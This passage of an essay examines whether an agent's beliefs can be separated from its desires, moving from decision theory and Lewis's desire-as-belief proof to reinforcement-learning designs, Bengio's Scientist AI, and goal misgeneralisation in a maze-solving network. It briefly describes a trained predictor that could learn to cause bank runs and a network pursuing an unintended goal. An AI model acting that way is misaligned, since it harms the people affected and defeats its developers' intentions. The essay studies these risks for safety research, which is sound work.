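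We might hope to tell Ann and Ben apart by giving them evidence, since evidence should change their beliefs and leave their basic desires alone. Suppose both know that the sky is dark on 80% of mornings before rain and on 20% of mornings before dry weather. On a dark morning, Ann's probability of rain rises to 4/5 and Ben's to 8/9. Ann's expected utility is then 5.6 for taking the umbrella and 1.6 for leaving it, and Ben's is 28/9 and 8/9. For both of them, taking it has 3.5 times the expected utility of leaving it, so both take it. On a clear morning, Ann's probability falls to 1/5 and Ben's to 1/3. Ann's expected utility is then 4.4 for taking the umbrella and 6.4 for leaving it, and Ben's is 11/3 and 16/3, so both leave it at home.

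Ann and Ben keep acting alike because of how Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, uses evidence. It multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Ann and Ben use the same likelihoods, so Ben's extra factor of 2 for rain remains after the update, and his halved utilities still cancel it. If they disagreed about how well a dark sky predicts rain, they could act differently, unless Ben's utilities also depended on the sky in a way that compensated for the disagreement.

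### When the same prize is worth less in the rain

The trade works only if utility depends on the state of the world as well as on the outcome. People who use it to argue against strong orthogonality can leave this condition implicit, by writing utility as a function of the outcome and then dividing it by a weight that depends on the state. The condition is easy to miss in the umbrella example, because each result happens in only one kind of weather. But if Ann values a bowl of soup at 6 whatever the weather, Ben must value the same soup at 6 in the dry and at 3 in the rain.

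The best-known theory of choice under uncertainty doesn't allow for someone like Ben. The American statistician Leonard Savage published it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage separated states of the world, which the agent has beliefs about, from outcomes, which it has desires about. He proved that if an agent's preferences between actions obey certain axioms, then exactly one probability function represents its beliefs and one utility function represents its desires, apart from the choice of zero and unit on the utility scale. If that result held without further assumptions, behaviour alone would tell an agent's beliefs from its desires.

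The uniqueness depends on giving each outcome a single utility that applies in every state. *State independence*, a textbook chapter, describes these constant outcomes as a key element of Savage's approach. One of his axioms, State Neutrality, says that finding out which state is actual should not change how an agent ranks outcomes. But this axiom can't exclude Ben. If Ann prefers soup to bread in all weathers, so does he, though he cares half as much about the difference when it rains. No axiom about preferences could exclude Ben and admit Ann, because their preferences are identical. Savage excluded Ben by choosing to look only for utility functions that are the same in every state. Someone who used his theorem to infer Ben's beliefs would conclude that Ben thinks the probability of rain is 1/2.

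The value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. A football fan who turns down a generous bet on a rival team may think that the rivals will lose, or that no amount of money would be much fun if they won. A defender of Savage could reply that money after a defeat and money after a victory are different outcomes, and give them different utilities. But Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including bizarre ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. If we write the state into every outcome, the agent has to compare many such acts, which nobody could perform, so we can't learn those preferences from its real choices.

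### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the division between states and outcomes. In his theory, probability and desirability both apply to propositions, such as that it will rain or that Ann will take her umbrella. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) gives the rule that connects the two. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

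Preferences leave some freedom here too. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated the conditions under which preferences have a representation of Jeffrey's kind, and how far they determine it. If a probability function P and a desirability function V represent an agent's preferences, then so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d) and V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

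for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, so that better propositions stay better. The factor cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A that has any chance of being true, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. And that factor must equal 1 for a proposition that is bound to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out what is unusual about this. Most theories let us rescale the utilities by themselves, but Jeffrey's transformations act on probability and utility together.

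For example, with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, the formulas turn Dora's view of tomorrow's weather into Eve's.

| | Dora's probability | Dora's desirability | Eve's probability | Eve's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Cloud | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

Dora thinks that sun and rain are equally likely, and would like the sun as much as she would dislike the rain. Eve thinks that sun is three times as likely as rain, but would dislike the rain three times as much as she would like the sun. If you told either of them that tomorrow would bring sun or rain but not cloud, she would find this news no better or worse than the news that it would be cloudy. They also have the same preferences about every other piece of news concerning sun, cloud and rain.

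Eve thinks that sun is more likely than rain and Dora doesn't, so their opinions differ, not just the numbers attached to them. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that this kind of difference also arises in Jeffrey's full theory, which has infinitely many propositions. When that theory allows two probability functions for the same preferences, the functions must rank some pair of propositions differently by likelihood.

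Jeffrey's theory does leave less freedom than there was in Ben's case. The factor that multiplies a proposition's probability depends only on how desirable that proposition is, so two equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities. Raising the probabilities of good things means lowering those of bad ones, and vice versa. If desirability had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0, because otherwise the factor would be negative for some propositions. The probabilities would then be unique. So in Jeffrey's theory, preferences alone could fix an agent's beliefs only if there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for that agent.

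### When the agent may also make mistakes

Ann, Ben, Dora and Eve all choose perfectly, given their beliefs and desires. Real agents don't, and if we don't know how an agent goes wrong, its behaviour reveals even less about what it wants.

This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what this method could infer without any assumptions about how rational people are. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner covers everything between what a person wants and what she does, including her false beliefs,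 biases and limited foresight.

They then assumed that the observer knows the person's whole policy, and so can already predict everything she will do. Even then, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for every reward function and every policy there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is simple, since there is always a planner that produces a given policy whatever the reward function is.

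Recall the woman who leaves work early to buy cough medicine for her son. The obvious explanation is that she wants the medicine and plans fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations, which fit everything she does equally well:

- She wants nothing, and would do the same things whatever she wanted.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and always does what she wants most at that moment.
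- She wants, at each moment, not to do what she is doing, and always does what she wants least at that moment.

The obvious explanation also has an inverted version, in which she wants her son to go without the medicine and her planning is exactly as bad at achieving what she wants as her real planning is good at it. We can construct this version by reversing the sign of her reward function and having the planner reverse it again before doing anything else.

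Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these explanations, however contrived they seem, by preferring the simplest one, as scientists often do when many theories fit their data, because simplicity favours the wrong explanations. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. We can get the woman's policy from any pair that fits her behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. The inverted explanation is also only slightly longer than the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

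This proof has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation of the woman's behaviour is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as picking the largest number from a list, have short programs.

They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. To say what someone really wants, we have to say exactly which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to get such details right. It would also contain judgments that aren't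 in the policy. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Some people also change their minds about which of their own choices were rational after hearing an argument.

Yet people work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we didn't learn these by observation alone. They hope that an AI system might need only a few of them. Similarly, Savage's decision to give each outcome one utility picks out one division between beliefs and desires, and no choice the agent makes could show that this division is wrong.

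Our usual assumptions about desires and mistakes probably work well for people because we are people, but they are riskier for a neural network, which may differ from us in both.

### Could a desire just be a belief about what is good?

If we can't tell beliefs from desires by observing choices, an anti-Humean might argue that to desire something is just to believe that it is good. The philosopher David Lewis gave a proof that the simplest form of this view is false.

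*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with an academic department that has to hire either Meane or Neiss. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. The anti-Humean says that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that your desire to hire the best candidate moved you. It is a cold desire, unlike your warm desire for Neiss's company, but Lewis sees no reason why only warm desires should motivate people.

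He then turned the anti-Humean view into an equation. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, the strength of a rational person's desire for A always equals the probability she gives to A°, the proposition that A is good. For simplicity, we assume that a thing is either good or not, with no degrees. Lewis published a simpler version of the proof in 1996, and the proof below follows the presentation of that version in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell 2017).

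1. According to the thesis, V(A) = P(A°). This must hold for every proposition A and whatever probabilities the person has.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. If V<sub>A</sub> is her desirability function after she learns A, then V<sub>A</sub>(A) = V(A). You may be sorry to hear that Meane got the job, but the news doesn't make his getting it any better or worse.
3. The thesis must still hold after she learns A. Her probability for A° is then P(A° | A), the probability of A° given A, so V<sub>A</sub>(A) = P(A° | A).
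4. It follows from these three steps that P(A° | A) = P(A°). In other words, whether A is true and whether A is good must be independent in her eyes.
5. Bayesian updating can destroy this independence. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: A is true and good, true but not good, good but not true, and neither. Then P(A°) and P(A° | A) are both 1/2, as step 4 requires. She now learns that A is either true or good, or both. This rules out the last possibility and raises each of the others to 1/3. P(A°) rises to 2/3, but P(A° | A) is still 1/2.

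A reliable colleague might tell you, for example, that either Meane will get the job or it would be good if he did. You now have more reason than before to think that it would be good. But if you suppose that he will get the job, the remark gives you no more reason to think that it would be good, because the remark would be true either way. The exact probabilities don't matter, provided that all four combinations of his getting the job or not and its being good or not have some chance of being true. Lewis concluded that we have to give up either the thesis or Bayesian updating, and that we should give up the thesis.

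Hájek and Pettit point out that updates of this kind can move desire far from the probability of goodness, so it doesn't help an anti-Humean to weaken the thesis and say only that desire is close to that probability or proportional to it.

Bradley and List (2009) give one of the clearest replies in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. They describe each possible world by two lists, one of plain facts and one of facts about value. They suppose that a person's probability for a world is the probability of its plain facts multiplied by the probability of its values, so for her, plain facts are never evidence about values. If A is a plain fact and A° is purely about value, then A and A° are independent, however many plain facts she learns. Lewis's update makes them dependent only because "A or A°" mixes the two kinds of fact.

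Bradley and List think that a person who does take plain facts as evidence about values should reject step 2. Their example is a decathlete who is bad at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. She would prefer a world in which the high jump counts for more in deciding who is a great athlete. If she learned that she was going to do well in the 100 metres after all, she might prefer one in which the high jump counts for less. Her valuation of such worlds would then depend on what she believed, so it is no longer obvious that learning A should leave the desirability of A unchanged.

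The reply shows that the thesis is consistent with Bayesian updating, but only within tight limits. Most people think that facts are evidence about what is good. For example, when we learn that a drug causes strokes, we become less confident that it would be good for a patient to take it. Rejecting step 2 also doesn't save the version of the thesis that Lewis attacked. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that step 2 contradicts the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using, which would undermine his proof. But it also refutes every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness, without using step 2.

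Another version, which holds up better, says that how much a person desires A is P(G | A), the probability that something good happens (G) given that A is true. According to Campbell, Lewis called this a "comparatively simple and unproblematic" form of anti-Humeanism and didn't try to refute it. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) defended the related view that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and thought that Humeans could accept it too. However, *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) shows that the P(G | A) version can satisfy three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

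Lewis took G to be an objective good, the same for every rational agent, so that two agents with the same beliefs would have to want the same things. Campbell thinks that an anti-Humean can let G differ between agents. But then a Humean will ask why one agent judges actions by their chance of leading to paperclips and another by their chance of leading to happiness, when the two agree about all of those chances. This looks like a difference in desire. We can write a desire into the beliefs by choosing G to suit the agent, much as we could give Ben any probability of rain by adjusting his utilities. But evidence changes what the agent thinks will lead to G and never which proposition G is, so G functions as a desire even if we call it part of the agent's beliefs.

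Lewis's theorem is a weaker obstacle to besires in neural networks than in ideal agents. It applies to agents that revise their probabilities perfectly, and *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* offers, as one reply, that the refutation concerns only such hyper-idealised agents. A trained network need not update by Bayes' rule, and it may never consider a proposition like "A or A°". So it could use a single state both to represent that something is good and to pursue it. It would then sometimes behave inconsistently, as many networks already do.

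### What looking inside could add

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour, however much of it, needs a further assumption to say what the agent believes and what it wants. There may still be a fact about which beliefs and desires it has. Two machines can make the same choices by different internal processes, and someone who can examine those processes has more evidence than someone who sees only the choices.

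Suppose that Ann and Ben are machines, and an engineer finds a number in Ben's memory that is now 2/3, rises when the sky darkens, and multiplies the utilities for rain. If it rains on about two thirds of the days when the number is 2/3, the number matches the weather as a belief should. She may also find that Ben uses the same number to predict how full the water butt will be by evening, a calculation that doesn't involve his utilities. If she had instead found 1/2 and Ann's utilities, she would have had good reason to attribute Ann's beliefs to Ben, even though his choices would have been the same.

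Changing the machine can provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations predict the same behaviour under an agent's current reward function, but different behaviour under a new one. An agent that plans well would start to pursue the new reward, while an agent that wanted nothing and acted without regard to reward would carry on as before. Nobody can replace a woman's desire for cough medicine to see what she does next, but researchers can try something similar with a network if they can find the part that holds its goal.

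Engineers also need assumptions, such as that a number which changes with the weather and feeds into several calculations is a belief. A determined sceptic could call it something else. But these assumptions are easier to defend than the ones we need when we have only behaviour to go on, because they describe what beliefs and desires do and can turn out to be false of a particular machine.

A machine may also have no separate beliefs and desires, like the network that converts each bet directly into probability times value. Suppose it stores only four numbers: 3 for having the umbrella in the rain, 2 for having it in the dry, 0 for being without it in the rain, and 4 for being without it in the dry. These are Ann's probabilities multiplied by her utilities, but they are also one and a half times the same products for Ben, and the machine contains neither Ann's beliefs nor Ben's.

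## Which designs keep an agent's goals apart from its world model?

Engineers can build an agent with one part for what it knows and another for what it pursues, or they can train a single set of weights for both. Reinforcement learning has produced agents of both kinds and several kinds in between.

### A corridor with five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it can move one cell left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, which ends the walk. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, the discount factor. Moving right from cell 4 earns the reward at once and is worth 1. Moving right from cells 3, 2 and 1 is worth 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, because the reward comes one, two or three steps later.

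A fully factored agent has three parts. Its world model lists where each move leads from each cell, which takes ten entries for five cells and two moves. Its reward function has one entry, a reward for cell 5. Its planner uses the world model to work out where sequences of moves would lead, and the reward function to choose between them.

Q-learning merges the agent's goals with its world model. The agent stores only a table of how much each move is worth in each cell, assuming it acts well afterwards. After every move, it adjusts the entry for that move towards the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the best entry for the cell it reached, but it doesn't record which cell that was.

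Now someone moves the reward to cell 1. The columns below give the correct values before and after.

| Cell | Left, reward in 5 | Right, reward in 5 | Left, reward in 1 | Right, reward in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | (walk over) | (walk over) |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 5 | (walk over) | (walk over) | 0.729 | 0.656 |

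If we change the 5 in the planner's reward function to a 1, it walks left the next time it plans. The Q-learner has to relearn its table. For cell 3, the table still has 0.9 for moving right and 0.729 for moving left, so the Q-learner walks to cell 5 and gets no reward. It has to wander until it happens to enter cell 1. Even then, only the entry for moving left from cell 2 rises to 1, and each later walk down the corridor extends the update by at most one cell. Two entries for the middle cells stay the same, but only because cell 3 is equally far from both ends.

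Updating the Q-learner with a new fact is just as hard. Suppose the reward is still in cell 5, but someone bricks up the corridor between cells 3 and 4. We can update the planner by changing two entries in its world model, and its goal stays the same. The Q-table has no entry for what lies between two cells, so the Q-learner has to keep bumping into the wall, and each bump lowers its value for moving right by at most a tenth.

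The planner therefore passes the intervention test in both directions, while the Q-learner fails it in both. The test of role is harder to apply. The entry 0.9 responds to facts about the corridor like a belief and makes the agent go right like a desire, so it looks like a besire. A Humean could reply that it is a desire for a means, left over from a calculation whose other parts are missing. The agent has no record of the end it is pursuing, because the reward belongs to its environment, or of how moving right leads there. It is also doubtful that something so simple has any beliefs or desires.

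### Successor features and MuZero

A design called successor features splits the Q-table into two factors. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes each step by a list of features φ and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ · w. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w,

where ψ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it does a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The weights w hold the goal and ψ holds the knowledge, so if the reward changes, the agent has to relearn only w.

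In the corridor, we can use one feature for entering each cell. If an agent that always walks right starts in cell 1, it enters cell 2 now, cell 3 a step later, and so on, so its ψ for moving right is (0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729). With weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the move is worth 0.729, as before. To move the reward to cell 1, we change the weights to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). In cell 2, the agent now correctly values moving left at 1. It values moving right at 0 instead of 0.81, but still picks the better move. In cells 3 and 4, however, it values both moves at 0, because its features describe what happens if it takes one step and then walks right forever. As *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the features depend on the agent's current policy as well as on how the environment works. The agent would know what to do if it had also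 stored features for walking left, but it had no reason to learn those while the reward was in cell 5. Its knowledge is stored separately from its goal but still depends on the policy it learned for an earlier goal.

MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games, looks more like the planner. It uses a learned world model to search through possible futures. But *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, says that the usual separation between learning a model and planning with it may be a defect, because the agent then can't shape its model to suit its planning. It also says that models that reproduce every pixel of the screen use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant.

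MuZero's model turns the current position into a list of numbers, then uses that list and a proposed move to predict the next list and the reward. Another part of the network predicts from each list how good the position is and which moves the search will favour. Training compares these predictions with what happened and with the results of the search. It never requires the model to predict the next board or screen. If every cell of our corridor had a door of a different colour, and colour never affected the reward, a MuZero-style model could leave the colours out. The agent would then have to be retrained if someone later wanted it to find the green door.

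He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately such a model predicts the reward that various policies would earn. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, then compared each model's predictions with the rewards in the real environment. The predictions got worse as the policies became less like the one that had collected the agent's training data. MuZero still played better with search than without it, partly because it steers its search towards moves it already favours, where its model is more accurate. The researchers speculate that the model serves mostly as a richer way of representing values and policies.

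So MuZero's goal affects what its model contains. This is consistent with Hume's claim, since people's interests also affect what they learn. A birdwatcher who knows a lot about warblers may have no idea what cars her neighbours drive. If she became interested in cars, she would have a lot to learn, but her knowledge of warblers wouldn't interfere. MuZero likewise lacks runtime orthogonality because it is missing knowledge, not because the knowledge it has only makes sense given one goal.

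### Why engineers merge them anyway

Full factoring takes a lot of computation. A planner that looks four moves ahead in the corridor has to consider only 16 sequences of moves, but a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead means considering more than two million billion sequences. A trained policy or value table avoids most of this work by storing the results of past experience, but those results suit only the goal they came from. This trade-off is worthwhile for an agent that will only ever do one job or a few similar ones.

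The world model also has a drawback. An agent that must be ready for any goal has to learn and keep facts that are useless for its current one, such as the colours of the doors, while an agent with a fixed goal can ignore them. People seem to fall between the two. Most of us can easily plan a new route to work, but a typist who switches to a French keyboard keeps hitting the wrong keys for weeks.

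Given these drawbacks, a powerful AI may not have a goal that someone can remove and replace. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what designers could build. We can call that orthogonality in design, as opposed to orthogonality at runtime, which would let someone change a finished agent's goal. Q-learning has only the first. A finished Q-table is hard to redirect, but the same algorithm would learn to reach cell 1 exactly as easily as cell 5. If anything, that is slight evidence for strong orthogonality, though we can't learn much about minds from a five-cell corridor.

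Runtime orthogonality isn't always an advantage. If an agent's owner can give it a new goal by editing one line, someone who steals the agent can do the same.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

The argument about cost applies mostly to agents with a narrow range of goals, whereas a chatbot gets a new task every few minutes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that is good at achieving enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design.

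They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the whole state and receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of a perfect agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

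Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that for n greater than 1, someone who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The estimate improves as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate would still reveal the same probability to within 0.07 if it kept that rate for goals of depth 1,001.

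For example, suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and moving right from cell 3 succeeds with unknown probability. We offer the agent a choice between two goals. In both, it must try the move ten times, returning to cell 3 after each try. The first goal is to succeed at most r times, and the second is to succeed more than r times. The agent commits to one with its opening move, going left for the first goal or right for the second. We repeat the choice, raising r each time. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65 and the chance of more than seven is 0.38. A perfect agent therefore picks the second goal until r reaches 7, then switches to the first. From the switch we can infer that the probability is around 0.7, though the agent never stated one. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

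The method fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities. If we ask it to be in cell 4 on the next step, it should move right from cell 3 whether the move works 70% of the time or 20%, since moving left never works.

They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved for agents that could handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their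 environment and to agents that choose partly at random and have a δ below one half. It also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

This is consistent with the case of Ann and Ben, who made the same choices although their beliefs and desires differed. In that case, we had to infer both beliefs and desires from their choices. Here we know the agent's goal, because we gave it one, and we assume that the agent is fairly good at achieving it, so we can infer from its choices how the world works. But the theorem can't show that competent agents keep their goals separate from their knowledge, because it assumes that the agent accepts each new goal it is given.

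The theorem also doesn't show how the agent stores what it knows or, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, whether it uses that knowledge to plan. Suppose we give a corridor agent five Q-tables, one for reaching each cell. It can then reach any cell we choose, and anyone who studied all five tables could draw a map of the corridor. But the agent itself has no map, so if someone blocks the corridor, we have to correct each table separately.

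However, this design takes much more storage than a world model when an agent has many goals. The five tables need 40 entries, while the world model needs ten. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, the tables would need nearly two million entries and the world model 2,000. The number of goals grows even faster if they can combine several subgoals. Merging facts with goals is practical for an agent with one goal, but with thousands of goals it soon becomes more efficient to learn the facts once and reuse them. Work on MuZero-style models points to a similar conclusion. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model that only has to predict value correctly can be wrong about many other things, but as it has to cover more policies and kinds of value, fewer models meet the requirement, until only the true one is left.

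So competence at many goals probably pushes an agent towards knowledge that would serve any goal. The push may be weak when the goals are similar, as a customer service bot's are, and the theorem doesn't require an agent to learn about rare events. But the push seems strong enough that a network with no built-in world model might develop one, and researchers have reported planning inside networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

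### Do goals decide what the facts are?

A planner with a separate reward function is built on the assumption that an agent first represents the world and then evaluates it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) trace this assumption to Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". They note that reinforcement learning usually defines states without mentioning reward, then defines reward in terms of states. They propose instead that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a world model arise together from the agent's goal.

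Their example is a walk to the park. If you only want to get there, six routes count as the same. If you also want a coffee on the way, the routes fall into two groups, those that pass your favourite café and those that don't. They call each group a telic state, from the Greek word for purpose. More exactly, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over possible experiences, and a telic state is a set of distributions with the same rank. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we call various objects cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking, and that they don't need to have anything else in common.

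As evidence, Amir and colleagues cite findings that the brain's spatial maps change with an animal's current goal, and that some prefrontal areas carry information about value and task layout together. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that an agent's world model constantly makes recommendations that take account of the agent's internal state, rather than being a passive oracle for a decision-maker to consult.

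The theory of telic states may well be right about how animals represent things, but a Humean can accept most of it. Wanting coffee makes you notice which routes pass the café, but it doesn't change which routes do, and if the café has closed, you will find that out however much you want coffee. The theory also assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and doesn't address how the agent learned it. That model functions as a belief. The theory is a better argument against separation in read-out, because a researcher who probes a telic representation for facts about the routes may find only the facts that matter to the current goal.

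### A world model with no goals

If knowledge and goals can be separated, it should be possible to build a system that has only knowledge. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is trying to build one, called Scientist AI. His nonprofit, LawZero, says that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". It divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the things a system is able to do, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that forms theories about the world and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Its only "actions" would be to report those estimates. Hume would have expected such a system to be harmless, because he thought reason without passion never starts an action.

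Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. Their design, the Scientist AI, has two main safeguards against acquired goals, the first of which concerns the training data. An ordinary language model learns to write what people write, which may include their fears and ambitions. The Scientist AI would instead receive each text as a report that someone said something. From "torture is wrong" it would learn that somebody said so, and it would have to explain why, perhaps by supposing that the statement is true. The data would present only measurements, proofs and the like as facts.

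Under the second safeguard, consequence invariance, training must never reward the system for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which may then make the bank fail. A system rewarded for forecasts that came true after their release could learn to cause bank runs. The Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers couldn't influence its training, though it could still predict them. If a larger system needed to act, separate code that people can inspect would take the action. That code would also withhold any answer that the predictor gave too high a probability of causing harm.

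According to the main theorem, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. To define R, we sort the predictors that training might produce into bands by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, based on how common each predictor would be before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If at most one in a billion predictors in any band were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

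Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes in which the predictor underestimates the danger. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training favours harmful predictors over harmless ones that fit the data equally well. The second argument is more doubtful, because a network that predicts what people will do has to work out how someone with a given goal would pursue it, and it is hard to be confident that this ability would never start to steer the network's own answers. They reply that such steering would still require the same improbable pattern of mistakes. But if good predictors often came with a goal-seeking part, that part would be a common cause of the mistakes, and the pattern might not be so improbable.

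The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. It measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so the system may miss dangers that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues say what the sorting of texts must achieve but give no finished procedure for it. They also accept that they haven't fully solved how to get a network to report everything it knows, since some of its internal states might be impossible to translate into sentences. The original proposal had already acknowledged that a Scientist AI could come to behave like an agent, through deliberate changes or by accident.

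Even if the separation succeeded completely, anyone who had the predictor could add a goal to it, because a system that can predict the results of any action already has most of what a planner needs. In the corridor example, the goal was a single entry. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

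## Where do game-playing networks hold their goals?

The corridor agents' goals were easy to find because we had put them there. When a network acquires a goal in training, researchers have to search for it. Games are a good place to start because researchers can check every fact about a maze or a puzzle and know exactly what earned a reward, and the network wasn't trained on any text that might have given it human opinions.

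### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. One of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights, trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In later mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes steered it towards the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means a network stays competent in new situations but pursues something its developers didn't intend.

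In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which way the mouse would go in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a fork. Their predictions used the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice depends at least partly on the layout of the maze. The straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, which is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls.

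Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network for activations that tracked the cheese's location. The network is convolutional, so it processes the picture of the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, and each position in a channel corresponds to a region of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 activations in all. The researchers looked at the channels one by one and found eleven that were most active wherever the cheese was.

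To check that the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in all eleven with activations from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's decisions mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. The effect was much weaker away from the forks. Averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, replacing the activations changed the move probabilities by about 1%, whether or not the cheese was in the same place.

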